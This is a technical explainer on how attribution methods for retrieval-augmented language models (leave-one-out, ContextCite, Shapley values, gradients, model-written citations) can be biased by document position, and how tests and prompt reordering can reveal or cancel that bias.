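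ARC-JSD was also about 10.7% more accurate on average than the methods it was compared with. The researchers counted a result as correct if the dataset marks the top-scoring sentence as containing the evidence. This tests whether the method finds the right evidence, which may not be the text the model relied on.

### Linear surrogates and ContextCite

Removing one document at a time does not show how documents combine. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random subsets of documents and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the results.

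1. Divide the documents into sources, usually sentences, and draw a random list v of zeros and ones, where 0 means that a source is left out. Each source has a 50% chance of staying.
2. Compute the probability p of the original answer with only the remaining sources, and convert it to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit the equation logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d. The weight w_i is the score of source i.

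The fit uses Lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero. Lasso works with few passes because an answer usually depends on only a few sources. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 passes were enough to identify the two that mattered most. ContextCite ranked malicious instructions planted in the text as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases.

ContextCite also deletes sources, many at once. If the sources are 20 whole documents, the document from slot 20 is in slot 10.5 on average in the prompts that include it, while the document from slot 1 stays in slot 1. The weights therefore describe prompts of about half the original length, with most documents nearer the start. Position effects can change with prompt length, so these weights may not match the model's reliance on each document in the full prompt. In a footnote, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues mention placeholders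 as an alternative to deletion, which would avoid this problem but leave many blank passages in each prompt.

### Shapley values and two identical documents

If v(S) is the probability of the answer when only the documents in S are present, the Shapley value of document i among n documents is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all subsets S without i.

|S| is the number of documents in S, and the factorials give each subset size the same total weight. With two documents, each value is the average of two differences: what the document adds on its own, and what it adds when the other is already there.

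Suppose a prompt contains two identical copies of the newspaper article, and the model uses the copy in slot 1 more than the copy in slot 2. The table gives invented probabilities for the answer.

| Copies present | Placeholders | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The columns differ only when the first copy is missing. A placeholder keeps the second copy in slot 2, while deletion moves it to slot 1, producing the same prompt as deleting the second copy would.

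With placeholders, the values are

φ₁ = ½(0.7 − 0.1) + ½(0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4 and φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.1) + ½(0.7 − 0.7) = 0.2.

With deletion, each copy gets ½(0.7 − 0.1) + ½(0.7 − 0.7) = 0.3. In both cases the values add up to 0.6, which is how much the two copies together raise the answer's probability. The next table adds the scores from leaving out one document.

| Method | First copy | Second copy | Question answered |
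|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, placeholders | 0.4 | 0.2 | How much did each copy contribute from its own slot? |
| Shapley, deletion | 0.3 | 0.3 | How much is each copy worth if the other can take its slot? |
| Leave one out, placeholders | 0.2 | 0 | How much would the answer lose if this copy were blank? |
| Leave one out, deletion | 0 | 0 | How much would the answer lose if this copy were gone and the other moved up? |

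An auditor who wants to know what the model relied on in this prompt needs 0.4 and 0.2. Someone dividing a payment by content alone needs 0.3 and 0.3, because the two texts are the same. The zeros are also correct in the sense that the system could do without either copy if it kept the other, but they don't mean that neither copy mattered. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, warn that discarding both documents because of such scores would lose everything they contribute together. Here, discarding both would lower the probability to 0.1.

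When two copies of an article are adjacent, deleting either one leaves the same prompt, so deletion gives both copies the same value. If a hotel list were between them, deleting the first copy would leave the list before the article, and deleting the second would leave it after. Those prompts differ, so the copies could get different values. Deletion therefore can't replace averaging over document orders.

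### Why Shapley values do not average over prompt orders

The permutations in Shapley values are orders in which documents join the subset, and they do not shuffle the prompt. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard sampling procedure, in which the investigator draws a random joining order, adds the documents one at a time, and records how much each one changes v. If placeholders fill the gaps, every document stays in its own slot. With the joining order 3, 1, 2, for example, the first prompt has document 3 in slot 3 after two placeholders, the second has documents 1 and 3 in slots 1 and 3, and the third is the full prompt.

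Symmetry, one of the axioms that define the Shapley value, requires two documents i and j to have equal values if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every subset S that contains neither. The condition compares the documents' effects on the output, not their wording. With placeholders, the first copy alone gives 0.7 and the second alone gives 0.5, so the axiom allows the copies to have different values. In effect, the formula shares credit between documents in particular slots.

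Symmetry would remove the influence of position only if v ignored order. Chen and colleagues' version ignores order because they train a small network that treats sentences as an unordered set. The network learns to rank the sentences that people marked as evidence above the others. Its scores therefore can't depend on a sentence's position, but they also don't measure how much a particular language model relied on each sentence.

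*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing attribution methods assume one fixed order and therefore mix the effect of a feature's value with the effect of its position. The method it proposes averages over orders as well as subsets. For ten documents, the full calculation would cover 1,024 subsets in each of 3,628,800 orders, or about 3.7 billion combinations, so in practice this method also relies on sampling.

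### What sampling and grouping do to Shapley values

Even without reordering the documents, computing exact Shapley values for 20 documents takes more than a million forward passes. Sampling M random joining orders takes about M × n passes for n documents. Randl and colleagues instead use Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values by weighted regression on a sample of subsets. They run the model on at most ten subsets per document, or 100 for ten documents. They then repeat the regression on different parts of that sample and average the results, which makes the estimates more accurate without running the model again. Their best version pairs each subset with another containing exactly the documents it lacks.

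Unlike sampling, some shortcuts change what the Shapley values mean. Ye and Yoganarasimhan group documents with similar content, compute a Shapley value for each group, and divide it equally among the group's members. In tests on Amazon reviews, this reached a given accuracy with far fewer evaluations than ordinary sampling. In the example above, however, it would group the two copies and give each 0.3, even with placeholders. Equal shares suit their purpose, which is to pay authors fairly, but an auditor could not tell from them that the model relied mainly on the first copy.

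*MaxShapley* (2025) changes what v measures. A language model judge scores how well each source supports each key point of the answer, and a subset's value is the weighted sum of its best support score for each key point. Exact Shapley values then take little compute and require no access to the answering model, but they measure how well the sources support the answer rather than how much the model relied on them. If the judge scores each source separately, the order of the original prompt has no effect. Scoring all the sources in one prompt takes fewer calls but could introduce the judge's own position effects.

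### Citations written by the model

Citations require only a few extra tokens. The closest thing to a score is the probability that the model writes the marker "[i]" after a statement, given the prompt and the answer so far. This measures how likely the model is to cite document i, not how much it relied on the document.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of prompts that differed in whether the document was relevant. They copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model still preferred to start a citation. The model's preference for citing depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same entity, such as Uganda. Its representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. The researchers conclude that citing may be a separate process that runs in parallel with answering. Each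 prompt contained only one document, so the analysis helps explain whether the model cites, but not which document position it cites.

There is little direct evidence that citations favour certain slots in the prompt. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) covers two million citations of ten thousand web pages. The strongest predictor of citations was how well a page's content matched users' prompts, and a one-standard-deviation better match went with about 30% more citations. The study also recorded the best-matching paragraph's position on the page, which is different from the page's slot in the prompt.

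Citations can change even when the documents' text doesn't. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, labelled documents as written by a human or by a language model. In one test of Mistral, the relevant documents were machine-written and the others human-written. Relevant documents received 42.1% of citations when the labels were correct and 52.7% when they were swapped. If a label can shift citations this much, a document's position might too, but the experiment didn't test that.

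A direct test would put identical passages in two slots and count how often the model cites each. It should also vary the citation numbers independently of the slots. Otherwise, a preference for writing "[1]" would look the same as a preference for the first document.

### Choosing a method for open, closed and reasoning models

The table gives the cost of explaining one answer from 20 documents of 100 tokens each, beyond the run that produced the answer.

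| Method | Extra passes | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | None, if stored | Attention weights |
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | The network itself |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | The network itself |
| Token ablation | 2,000 | Probability of a fixed answer |
| Leaving out one document | 20 | Probability of a fixed answer |
| ARC-JSD, by document | 20 | Full next-token distributions |
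| ContextCite | 32–256 | Probability of a fixed answer |
| Shapley, exact | About 1 million | Probability of a fixed answer |
| Shapley, ten subsets per document | 200 | Probability of a fixed answer |
| Citations | None | The answer's text |

All of these methods can be used with an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Sampled Shapley values with placeholders or masks are the best way to find out what the model relied on in one prompt when several documents might contain the answer. If only one does, leaving out one document at a time is enough and takes a tenth of the computation. Training AT2 is worthwhile for someone who has to explain thousands of answers from the same model. Average attention and plain gradients are better suited to narrowing a long list of documents to a shortlist that the investigator can then check by ablation.

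Closed models often return only text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The investigator can still replace a document with filler text, run the prompt repeatedly, and estimate the probability of "1932" from the share of runs that give it. At a true probability of 0.5, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.07. Testing all 20 documents plus the full prompt at 100 runs each would take 2,100 calls and still miss small effects. Changing the date in one document to 1947 usually needs fewer runs, because an answer of 1947 indicates which document it came from. The model's citations can help the investigator choose which document to edit first.

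Reasoning models write at length before answering, which causes a problem for any attribution method that keeps this reasoning fixed. Suppose the reasoning includes the sentence "The article gives 1932". If the investigator removes the article but keeps the reasoning, the model can still copy the date from the reasoning. The answer's probability hardly changes, so the article scores near zero even though the date came from it.

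With an open reasoning model, an investigator can work in two stages. The first is to find which parts of the reasoning influenced the final response, as Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry did by applying AT2 to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The second is to treat those sentences as the text to explain and score the documents against them. Alternatively, the investigator can let the model write new reasoning after each ablation and compare the final answers. This captures the document's whole effect and also works for closed models that hide their reasoning, but it needs repeated runs because the reasoning varies between runs.

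Li and colleagues found that accuracy varied less with document position when models reasoned at length, so displaced documents may distort these comparisons less in reasoning models than in others. A reasoning model's attention and gradient scores can still be higher for documents in certain positions, even if moving a document rarely changes the answer.

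## Testing an attribution method for position bias

A flat position profile doesn't prove that an attribution method is good, so a test needs inputs for which the investigator knows, without using the method, what the scores should look like. Researchers have created such inputs by making the answer reveal which passage it came from, by training models on data with no pattern, and by shuffling search results so that a document's slot no longer depends on its relevance.

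### Prompts in which the answer reveals its source

Sun and colleagues built prompts in which two passages give different false answers to the same question. The test has five steps.

1. Ask the model the question without any passages and record what it remembers. Asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, for example, a model might answer "Newport".
2. Find two passages that contradict this answer and each other. In the example, one puts the headquarters in Ankara and the other in Calgary.
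3. Put both passages in front of the question and record the new answer. "Ankara" points to one passage, "Calgary" to the other, and "Newport" to memory.
4. Sort the cases by the passage that supplied the answer, and check whether the attribution method ranks that passage's tokens above the other's.
5. Swap the passages and repeat.

The researchers also ran a version in which one passage was about an unrelated subject. They tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models) on four datasets of simple facts.

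They compared token ablation, integrated gradients, the attention weights of one influential head in the last layer, and their own method, MechLight. MechLight searches all layers for the attention head that most raises the score of the model's answer relative to the rival answer's, then uses that head's attention weights as the token scores. The method therefore requires knowing the rival answer in advance, which the test supplies but an ordinary search prompt may not.

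### Two rank margins that detect different errors

To score a method, Sun and colleagues ranked the five highest-scoring tokens in each case from 1 (highest) to 5. The rank margin is the average rank of the unused passage's tokens minus that of the used passage's tokens. For example, if the used passage has the tokens ranked 1, 2 and 4, and the unused passage has those ranked 3 and 5, the averages are 2.33 and 4, and the margin is 1.67. A positive margin means that the method correctly ranked the used passage higher.

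The researchers also calculated a margin between groups of cases, which compares a passage's average rank when the model used the other passage with its average rank when the model used this one. A fixed preference for one slot affects the margin within cases but not the margin between groups, as these invented averages show.

| Passage that supplied the answer | Average rank of earlier passage | Average rank of later passage | Margin within cases |
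|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3.2 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Later | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

This method favours the later passage and picks it wrongly whenever the answer came from the earlier one. The margin between groups is still positive for both passages, because each ranks higher when the model used it. It is 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8 for the earlier passage and 2.8 − 2.0 = 0.8 for the later one. An auditor with a single highlighted answer has no second group to compare it with, so the margin between the two passages within a case is the one that matters for an audit.

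MechLight did best overall of the four methods, both between groups and within cases. Its margins between groups were consistently positive, but its margins within cases turned negative in the two datasets with longer passages when the answer came from the later passage. The last-layer attention scores had the same bias towards the earlier passage. Ablation and integrated gradients had the opposite bias, with negative margins when the answer came from the earlier passage. These preferences persisted when the researchers swapped the passages.

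Even the longer prompts appear to contain only about 1,050 to 1,410 characters of passage text, or roughly 200 words. The paper lists average lengths without a unit, but they appear to be character counts, because the one-sentence passages about capital cities have an average length of 38.

In the longer datasets, some of ablation's largest negative margins between groups came from cases where the model used the earlier passage. That is, ablation ranked that passage's tokens lower when the model had used them than when it hadn't. Sun and colleagues read this as a preference for the later passage, but a fixed preference would cancel in this comparison, so something else must have contributed. They suggest elsewhere that ablation is unstable in long inputs, where many tokens have nearly equal effects and the replacement token can disturb the model.

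The researchers also found that MechLight's top scores removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which passage the model used, and ablation's removed 17.9%. If the two passages supplied the answer equally often, these figures would correspond to clues that were right about 78% and 74% of the time (this conversion is not from the paper). Position bias need not lower these figures. If a method always adds 0.1 to the later passage's score, anyone who knows this can subtract it, so the scores contain as much information as before. But a user who only looks at the highlights doesn't make that correction.

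### What opposite biases on the same models imply

A model that prefers later passages will take more of its answers from them, but an attribution method should still identify the source of each answer correctly. Sun and colleagues sorted the cases by source, so a method that did so would have had positive margins in both groups. Ablation and integrated gradients failed in one group, and the attention-based methods failed in the other. By this standard, all four methods made errors that depended on position.

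However, an output can depend on text other than the source of the answer. Suppose the model takes "Ankara" from the earlier passage, but the later passage repeats the club's name and so helps the model connect the question with the passages. Blanking out the name there might lower the score of "Ankara" more than blanking out any word in the earlier passage, in which case ablation would highlight the later passage. The highlight would be misleading about where "Ankara" came from but correct about what the output depended on. If the model is generally more sensitive to text near the question, a real position effect in the model would look like an artefact of the attribution method in this test.

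Sun and colleagues therefore do not separate the two explanations. The biases were strongest in the Pythia models, which suggests that the model contributes to them. The methods also differ in what they measure and in the artefacts they can introduce.

The missing evidence is a separate measurement of how much each whole passage mattered, which an investigator could get by replacing one passage at a time with filler of the same length. If token ablation ranked the later passage higher but replacing the earlier one changed the answer's probability more, the token scores would be wrong. If replacing the later passage changed the probability more, the ranking would reflect a real effect.

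The test also can't show whether a method undervalues documents in the middle of a prompt, because it uses only two passages. It covers only short answers that come from one passage and contradict the model's memory, whereas a real answer may combine several documents. When the documents agree with the model's memory, the answer doesn't show which of them it came from.

### Strings with random labels

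Another way to know what the scores should look like is to use text that contains nothing predictive of the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated strings of 20 tokens and gave each string one of two labels at random. One dataset mixed the words "table" and "the" with full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third put a fixed set of punctuation marks in random order. Each dataset had 8,000 strings for training and 1,000 for testing.

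The researchers trained two small classifiers on the strings, BERT (110 million parameters) and the newer ModernBERT (149 million), each ten times with different random seeds. As intended, the classifiers did no better than chance on new strings. The researchers then applied six attribution methods and recorded the position of the highest-scoring token in each string. Position is unrelated to the label, so without bias each of the 20 positions should hold the top token in about 5% of strings.

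Kamp and colleagues compared the resulting position profiles using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is normally the square root of the divergence used in ARC-JSD. The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles that don't overlap. They calculated three measures.

- Consistency is the average distance between the profiles from different seeds. A low value means that retraining the classifier hardly changes the pattern.
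- Aggregate bias is the distance between a method's profile, pooled over the ten seeds, and a flat one. It includes any bias from the model as well as from the method.
- Attribution bias is a method's average distance from the other five methods on the same model. A model's own bias should appear in every method, so a large value points to the method.

The table gives the aggregate position bias.

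| Method | Words, BERT | Words, ModernBERT | Stops and commas, BERT | Stops and commas, ModernBERT | Punctuation, BERT | Punctuation, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
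| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

LIME fits a simple model to the results of removing random sets of tokens, much as ContextCite does. Partition SHAP approximates Shapley values by grouping tokens.

Plain gradients had the most position bias in five of the six columns. The largest difference was in ModernBERT on stops and commas, where plain gradients scored 0.66 and strongly favoured the first token, while integrated gradients scored 0.16. To put these numbers in perspective, a method that chose the first token in 76% of strings and spread its other choices evenly would score about 0.66. One that chose it in 16% of strings would score about 0.16. (These percentages are calculated from the definition and are not in the paper.)

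Small changes in a method also affected position bias. Multiplying each score by the input lowered the bias of plain gradients in five columns and left it unchanged in the sixth, but it raised the bias of integrated gradients in all six. Two tools labeled "integrated gradients" could therefore have quite different position profiles if only one of them multiplies by the input.

Within each column, every method is applied to the same trained classifiers and strings, so the model alone can't explain the differences between methods. In every column, the method with the highest aggregate bias also differed most from the others. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the bias probably comes from the method.

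The comparison between methods supports that conclusion better than any single profile does. Random labels are unrelated to position, but a classifier's output may still respond more to some positions than to others because of its architecture or earlier training. A plain gradient that is largest at the first token may accurately reflect such a response, even if removing the token would change the output little. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are accurate, since several methods can share a bias.

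### Why standard faithfulness scores miss the bias

Developers often evaluate attribution methods with two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both compare the model's confidence on the full input with its confidence on a reduced input. For sufficiency, the reduced input contains only the highest-scoring tokens; for comprehensiveness, it contains everything else. If a method has found the tokens that matter, keeping only those tokens should preserve the prediction, and removing them should weaken it.

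Kamp and colleagues calculated both measures on the punctuation strings. Plain gradients applied to BERT scored 0.00 on each, although their position bias on these strings was 0.44. The other methods scored between −0.07 and 0.01 across both models. No single token affected these classifiers much, so removing the first token had about as little effect as removing any other, and a method could select it every time without lowering its scores.

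The failure also occurs in trained models. Sun and colleagues calculated comprehensiveness for their four methods with two passages in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, MechLight had the lowest score on both datasets they checked, although it was the best method overall at showing which passage the model had used. A tool's documentation may therefore report a good faithfulness score but give no information about position bias.

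### The same sentences in every order

Random strings are unlike real documents, so Kamp and colleagues also trained the classifiers to recognise causal statements. They joined three sentences that all described a cause and effect, or three that did not. They used all six orders of each trio, so every sentence appeared twice in each position. If one sentence contains the strongest evidence and position has no effect, the top token should fall in each position equally often.

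Both classifiers did this task almost perfectly. BERT's top tokens fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially when the text contained no causal statement. ModernBERT had less bias overall. Its aggregate bias was 0.01 to 0.03 for non-causal texts and ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with Partition SHAP for causal texts. These values aren't directly comparable with those for the random strings, because this test has three positions instead of 20.

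The design balances content across positions, but it doesn't show whether BERT relied more on the last sentence. With three causal sentences in the input, a classifier could use any of them and be right. If BERT did prefer the last one, an attribution method that correctly reported this would look biased.

Both classifiers are encoders that output a label instead of text. They have no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other token, and they lack one of the main sources of primacy in chat models. So although plain gradients favoured the first comma in ModernBERT's input, they may not favour the first document in a chat model's prompt.

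An investigator could adapt the procedure by filling a prompt with ten copies of the same hotel list, asking an unrelated question, such as when a bridge opened, and scoring each copy with the attribution method. Since the copies are identical, any difference in their scores must come from position. Replacing one copy at a time with filler of the same length would show how much of that difference comes from the model rather than the attribution method. If replacing any copy has the same effect, but the method scores the first copy five times as high as the others, the difference is an artefact of the method.

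### Shuffled search results

Tests with artificial text show what a method can get wrong, but an auditor usually starts with scores from real search prompts, where a document's rank is confounded with its relevance. On PopQA, a collection of questions about individual people, places and works, the two retrievers used by Randl and colleagues put a relevant document first for 82% and 84.5% of questions.

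Shuffling the documents breaks the link between a document's position and its relevance. Randl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, using 200 questions from PopQA and 100 from each of two other collections. In ranked prompts, the average Shapley values were higher for the first few of the ten documents, but they evened out after shuffling. The researchers conclude that these models can avoid primacy when prompts are short.

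The prompt included a statement that the documents were ranked, which complicates this result. If the shuffled prompts also included it, the even scores suggest that the statement had little effect on its own.

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers replaced the instructions with generic ones that didn't mention ranking, using about 40% of the questions from two collections. Gemma's profile on one collection still became flatter after shuffling, but Llama's changed little, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of stronger primacy. The even scores may therefore depend on the model and the instructions as well as the documents.

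How the researchers removed documents could also have flattened the profile. They rebuilt the prompt from each subset without leaving gaps, which moved late documents closer to the start, as with ContextCite. The scores therefore understate any disadvantage of being last. A flat profile would have been stronger evidence that the models had no position effect if the researchers had replaced the removed documents with placeholders.

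### An alignment score that mixes slot and relevance

Randl and colleagues also developed a score for how well a model's use of documents matches the retriever's ranking. They call it WARG. They first scale the positive Shapley values so that they add up to 1, and count a document as used if its share is more than 1.5 times an even share. With ten documents, the threshold is 15%. The score is then

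WARG = (mean importance of used documents − mean importance of the others) / (largest possible value of this difference).

Importance here means the retriever's score for a document, and the largest possible value is calculated for the same number of used documents. A score of 1 means the model used the documents the retriever ranked highest, and −1 means it used those ranked lowest.

To validate WARG, the researchers tested two block orders, one with the five best search results in slots 1 to 5 and five random documents after them, and one with the random documents first. For this comparison, they assigned importance by slot, in equal steps from first to last, instead of taking it from the retriever.

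If importance falls from 10 in slot 1 to 1 in slot 10, a single used document in slot 1 has an importance of 10, and the other nine average 5. The difference is 5, the largest possible, so WARG is 1. If the used document is in slot 6 instead, its importance is 5 and the others average 50/9, or 5.56. The difference is −0.56, and WARG is −0.56 / 5 = −0.11.

A model that always uses the best search result and ignores position scores 1 when the search results come first, because the best one is in slot 1, and −0.11 when the random documents come first, because the same document is then in slot 6. The scores are asymmetric because the best result is at the start of its block in both orders. Someone who expected equal and opposite scores, such as 1 and −1, from a model without position bias could mistake this asymmetry for primacy.

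The actual averages for PopQA with one of the retrievers have the same kind of asymmetry.

| Model | Search results first | Random documents first | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | −0.34 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.73 | −0.30 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | −0.18 | 0.77 |

If position has no effect, moving all the used documents back by five slots should lower WARG by 10 / (10 − h), where h is the number of used documents. This follows from the definition of WARG but isn't in the paper. The drop should be 1.11 with one used document and 1.43 with three. Llama's drop is close to 1.11, so its unequal scores are compatible with no position effect. If Llama typically used three documents, though, its drop would be well short of the expected 1.43.

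Gemma's drop is too small under either assumption. Gemma may have relied on random documents because they came first, which would be a position effect. Some of them may also have scored high in both orders, which would reduce the drop without any position effect. The two averages can't distinguish these possibilities, but an investigator could use the individual scores to check whether the same random documents pass the threshold in both orders.

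Shuffled prompts are more informative because relevance no longer depends on slot. Most of their averages were close to zero, but on one collection of conversational questions, Qwen's were 0.27 and 0.25 with the two retrievers. If the researchers assigned importance by slot here too, these averages would mean that the documents Qwen used tended to come early, regardless of content. Chance would typically move an average over 100 questions by about 0.06, so this would suggest some primacy in the model or the method. If the researchers instead used the retriever's own importance scores, the averages would mean only that Qwen tended to use the more relevant documents.

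### Why the tests give different results

Sun and colleagues found strong position biases in all four of their methods, while Randl and colleagues found hardly any in theirs. Prompt length doesn't explain this contrast, although Randl and colleagues attribute their even scores to short prompts. Their ten documents had about 50 to 90 words each, in total several times as much text as the roughly 200 words in which Sun and colleagues found bias. Some methods were also heavily biased on the 20-token strings, which were even shorter. Length did make a difference within Sun and colleagues' study, where the biases appeared in the longer passages.

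The choice of models may explain part of it. Sun and colleagues found the strongest biases in the Pythia models, which are older than any of the three that Randl and colleagues tested. But both studies included a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, so model age is unlikely to be the full explanation.

The methods also worked on different units. Sun and colleagues ranked single tokens and kept the top five, while Randl and colleagues removed whole documents. Blanking out one word often changes little because the rest of the passage still makes the answer clear, whereas removing the only document with the answer usually changes a lot. Randl and colleagues found that a few documents per prompt scored high and the rest scored near zero.

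This difference in signal strength could reconcile much of the evidence. Suppose a method adds 0.02 to the score of whatever comes first. If the relevant document has a true score of 0.40 and the others have 0.01, the relevant document still ranks highest wherever it appears. If 20 tokens all have true scores between 0 and 0.01, the first token always scores highest. The random-label test deliberately creates the second situation, which makes it very sensitive to small artefacts. Kamp and colleagues found little bias in most of their results on causal sentences, where the classifiers had real evidence to use. None of the three studies varied signal strength directly, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

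Finally, the studies averaged their results differently. Sun and colleagues looked separately at answers from the earlier and the later passage, so successes in one group couldn't offset errors in the other. Randl and colleagues averaged over all their shuffled prompts. A method that gave slot 1 too much credit when the relevant document was elsewhere, and too little when it was there, could still have a flat average. Grouping the shuffled prompts by the relevant document's slot would reveal such errors.

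None of the studies tested a model that reasons at length before answering. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of such models varies less across slots, so a strongly uneven attribution profile for one of them would be more likely to come from the method. But an artefact can differ between models. In the random-label test, plain gradients scored 0.44 on BERT and 0.05 on ModernBERT with the same punctuation strings. An investigator therefore has to test the method on the model under audit, using documents of about the same number and length as those in the prompts to be explained.

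## Separating document from position by reordering the prompt

A document's high attribution score in one prompt may come from its content or from its position. An investigator can separate the two by counterbalancing, which means running the same documents in several orders, so that each document appears in each position, and comparing the average scores.

### The procedure and a worked example

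1. Save the answer that the model wrote for the original prompt. In every other order, score that same text instead of a new answer.
2. Move the last document to the front, and repeat until every document has occupied every slot. Three documents give the orders ABC, CAB and BCA, which are called rotations.
3. Compute the attribution scores in each order with the same method and settings.
4. Put the scores in a table with a row for each document and a column for each slot, and split each score into four parts:

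score = overall mean + document part + slot part + remainder

The document part is the document's mean minus the overall mean, and the slot part is the slot's mean minus the overall mean. The remainder is what these parts leave unexplained.

Document labels can distort step 1. In one example from Randl and colleagues, a model's answer begins "According to Document 1". If documents are numbered by position, "Document 1" means a different document after each rotation, and the saved answer becomes less probable for a reason unrelated to the facts. The investigator can label documents by title, or score only the words that state the fact. The investigator must also remove any claim in the prompt that the documents are ranked, because it would be false in most of the orders.

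Suppose a newspaper article (A), an engineer's report (B) and a guidebook page (C) all support the answer "1932", and the investigator computes Shapley values with placeholders. The values here are invented. Order ABC gives A 0.60, B 0.20 and C 0.10. Order CAB gives C 0.30, A 0.35 and B 0.25. Order BCA gives B 0.45, C 0.05 and A 0.40.

| Document | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Document mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
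| A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Slot mean | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A scores 0.15 more than B in every slot, but B has the highest score in the third order because it is in slot 1. Its 0.45 is the sum of the overall mean of 0.30, a document part of zero and a slot part of 0.15. Someone who ran only that order might wrongly conclude that B generally matters most.

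The scores in each order add up to 0.90. For Shapley values, this total is how much the three documents together raise the answer's probability. Reordering therefore moved credit between the documents without changing the answer's probability, so the change would not have shown up in a test of accuracy.

*BayesBench* (2026) rotates the order of multiple-choice options and includes a short proof that averaging over the rotations cancels a simple position bias. If each position adds a fixed amount to the probability of whatever option is there, every option receives each amount once over a full set of rotations. The amounts must add up to zero because the options' probabilities always add up to one, so the average recovers the unbiased probability. Attribution scores don't have to add up to one, so their averages may all be too high or too low by the same constant, but this doesn't affect comparisons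 between documents.

### What the remainder can contain

The invented scores leave no remainder in the four-part split, but real scores will. If A had scored 0.70 in slot 1 instead of 0.60, the split would put 0.044 of the extra 0.10 into the remainder and spread the rest over the other three parts.

Three runs can't show where the extra came from. It could be random error in a sampled Shapley estimate, an interaction in which slot 1 helps A more than it helps the other documents, or a neighbour effect, since A was in slot 1 only once, with B right after it. Repeating the three orders would show how much the scores vary by chance. Running the other three orders (ACB, BAC and CBA) would put each document in each slot again with its neighbours exchanged.

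A large remainder may also mean that adding the parts is the wrong model. Suppose only the article gives the date, and it scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 in the three slots, while two irrelevant documents always score zero. For slot 1, the split then predicts 0.4 for the article instead of 0.6, and 0.1 for an irrelevant document instead of zero. The all-or-nothing scores that Randl and colleagues found suggest that this case is common. Multiplying a document's usefulness by a slot weight describes such scores better. The document means still rank the documents correctly, because each document's usefulness is multiplied by the same set of slot weights.

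### Choosing which orders to run

With two documents, a swap is enough, and Sun and colleagues used one to test attribution methods. With more documents, running only the original order and its reverse saves time but can mislead. In the example, the reverse order CBA would give C 0.30, B 0.20 and A 0.40 if neighbours had no effect. The averages over the two orders would be A 0.50, B 0.20 and C 0.20. Because B is in the weak middle slot in both orders, it would appear to matter no more than C, although its mean over all slots is twice as high.

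Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 models on multiple-choice questions in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. They explain that combining an order with its reverse cancels a steady preference for early or late positions, but leaves any preference that is equal at both ends, such as a U-shaped one. On four-option questions, the preference that remained was on average about half the size of a model's original letter preference. Reversal is therefore a poor control for models that neglect the middle of the prompt.

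Rotations put each document in every slot equally often but mostly keep neighbours together. Over ten rotations of ten documents, each document directly follows the same neighbour nine times, whereas in random orders it would do so one time in ten. If the article came just before the report in the original order, a decoder-only model would process the report with access to the article in nine of the ten rotations. If a misleading document sits next to the article in the search results, rotation will hardly average out its effect on the article's score.

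When the number of documents is even, a balanced Latin square puts each document in each slot once and directly after every other document once, using only as many orders as there are documents. For four documents, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB do this. An odd number of documents usually needs twice as many orders as documents.

Random orders vary each document's neighbours well, but they don't put every document in every slot equally often. With 30 random orders of ten documents, about four of the 100 document-slot combinations would be missing on average. A better use of 30 runs is to shuffle the documents three times and run all ten rotations of each shuffled list. Each document then occupies each slot exactly three times with different neighbours, so the investigator can see whether an unusual score recurs.

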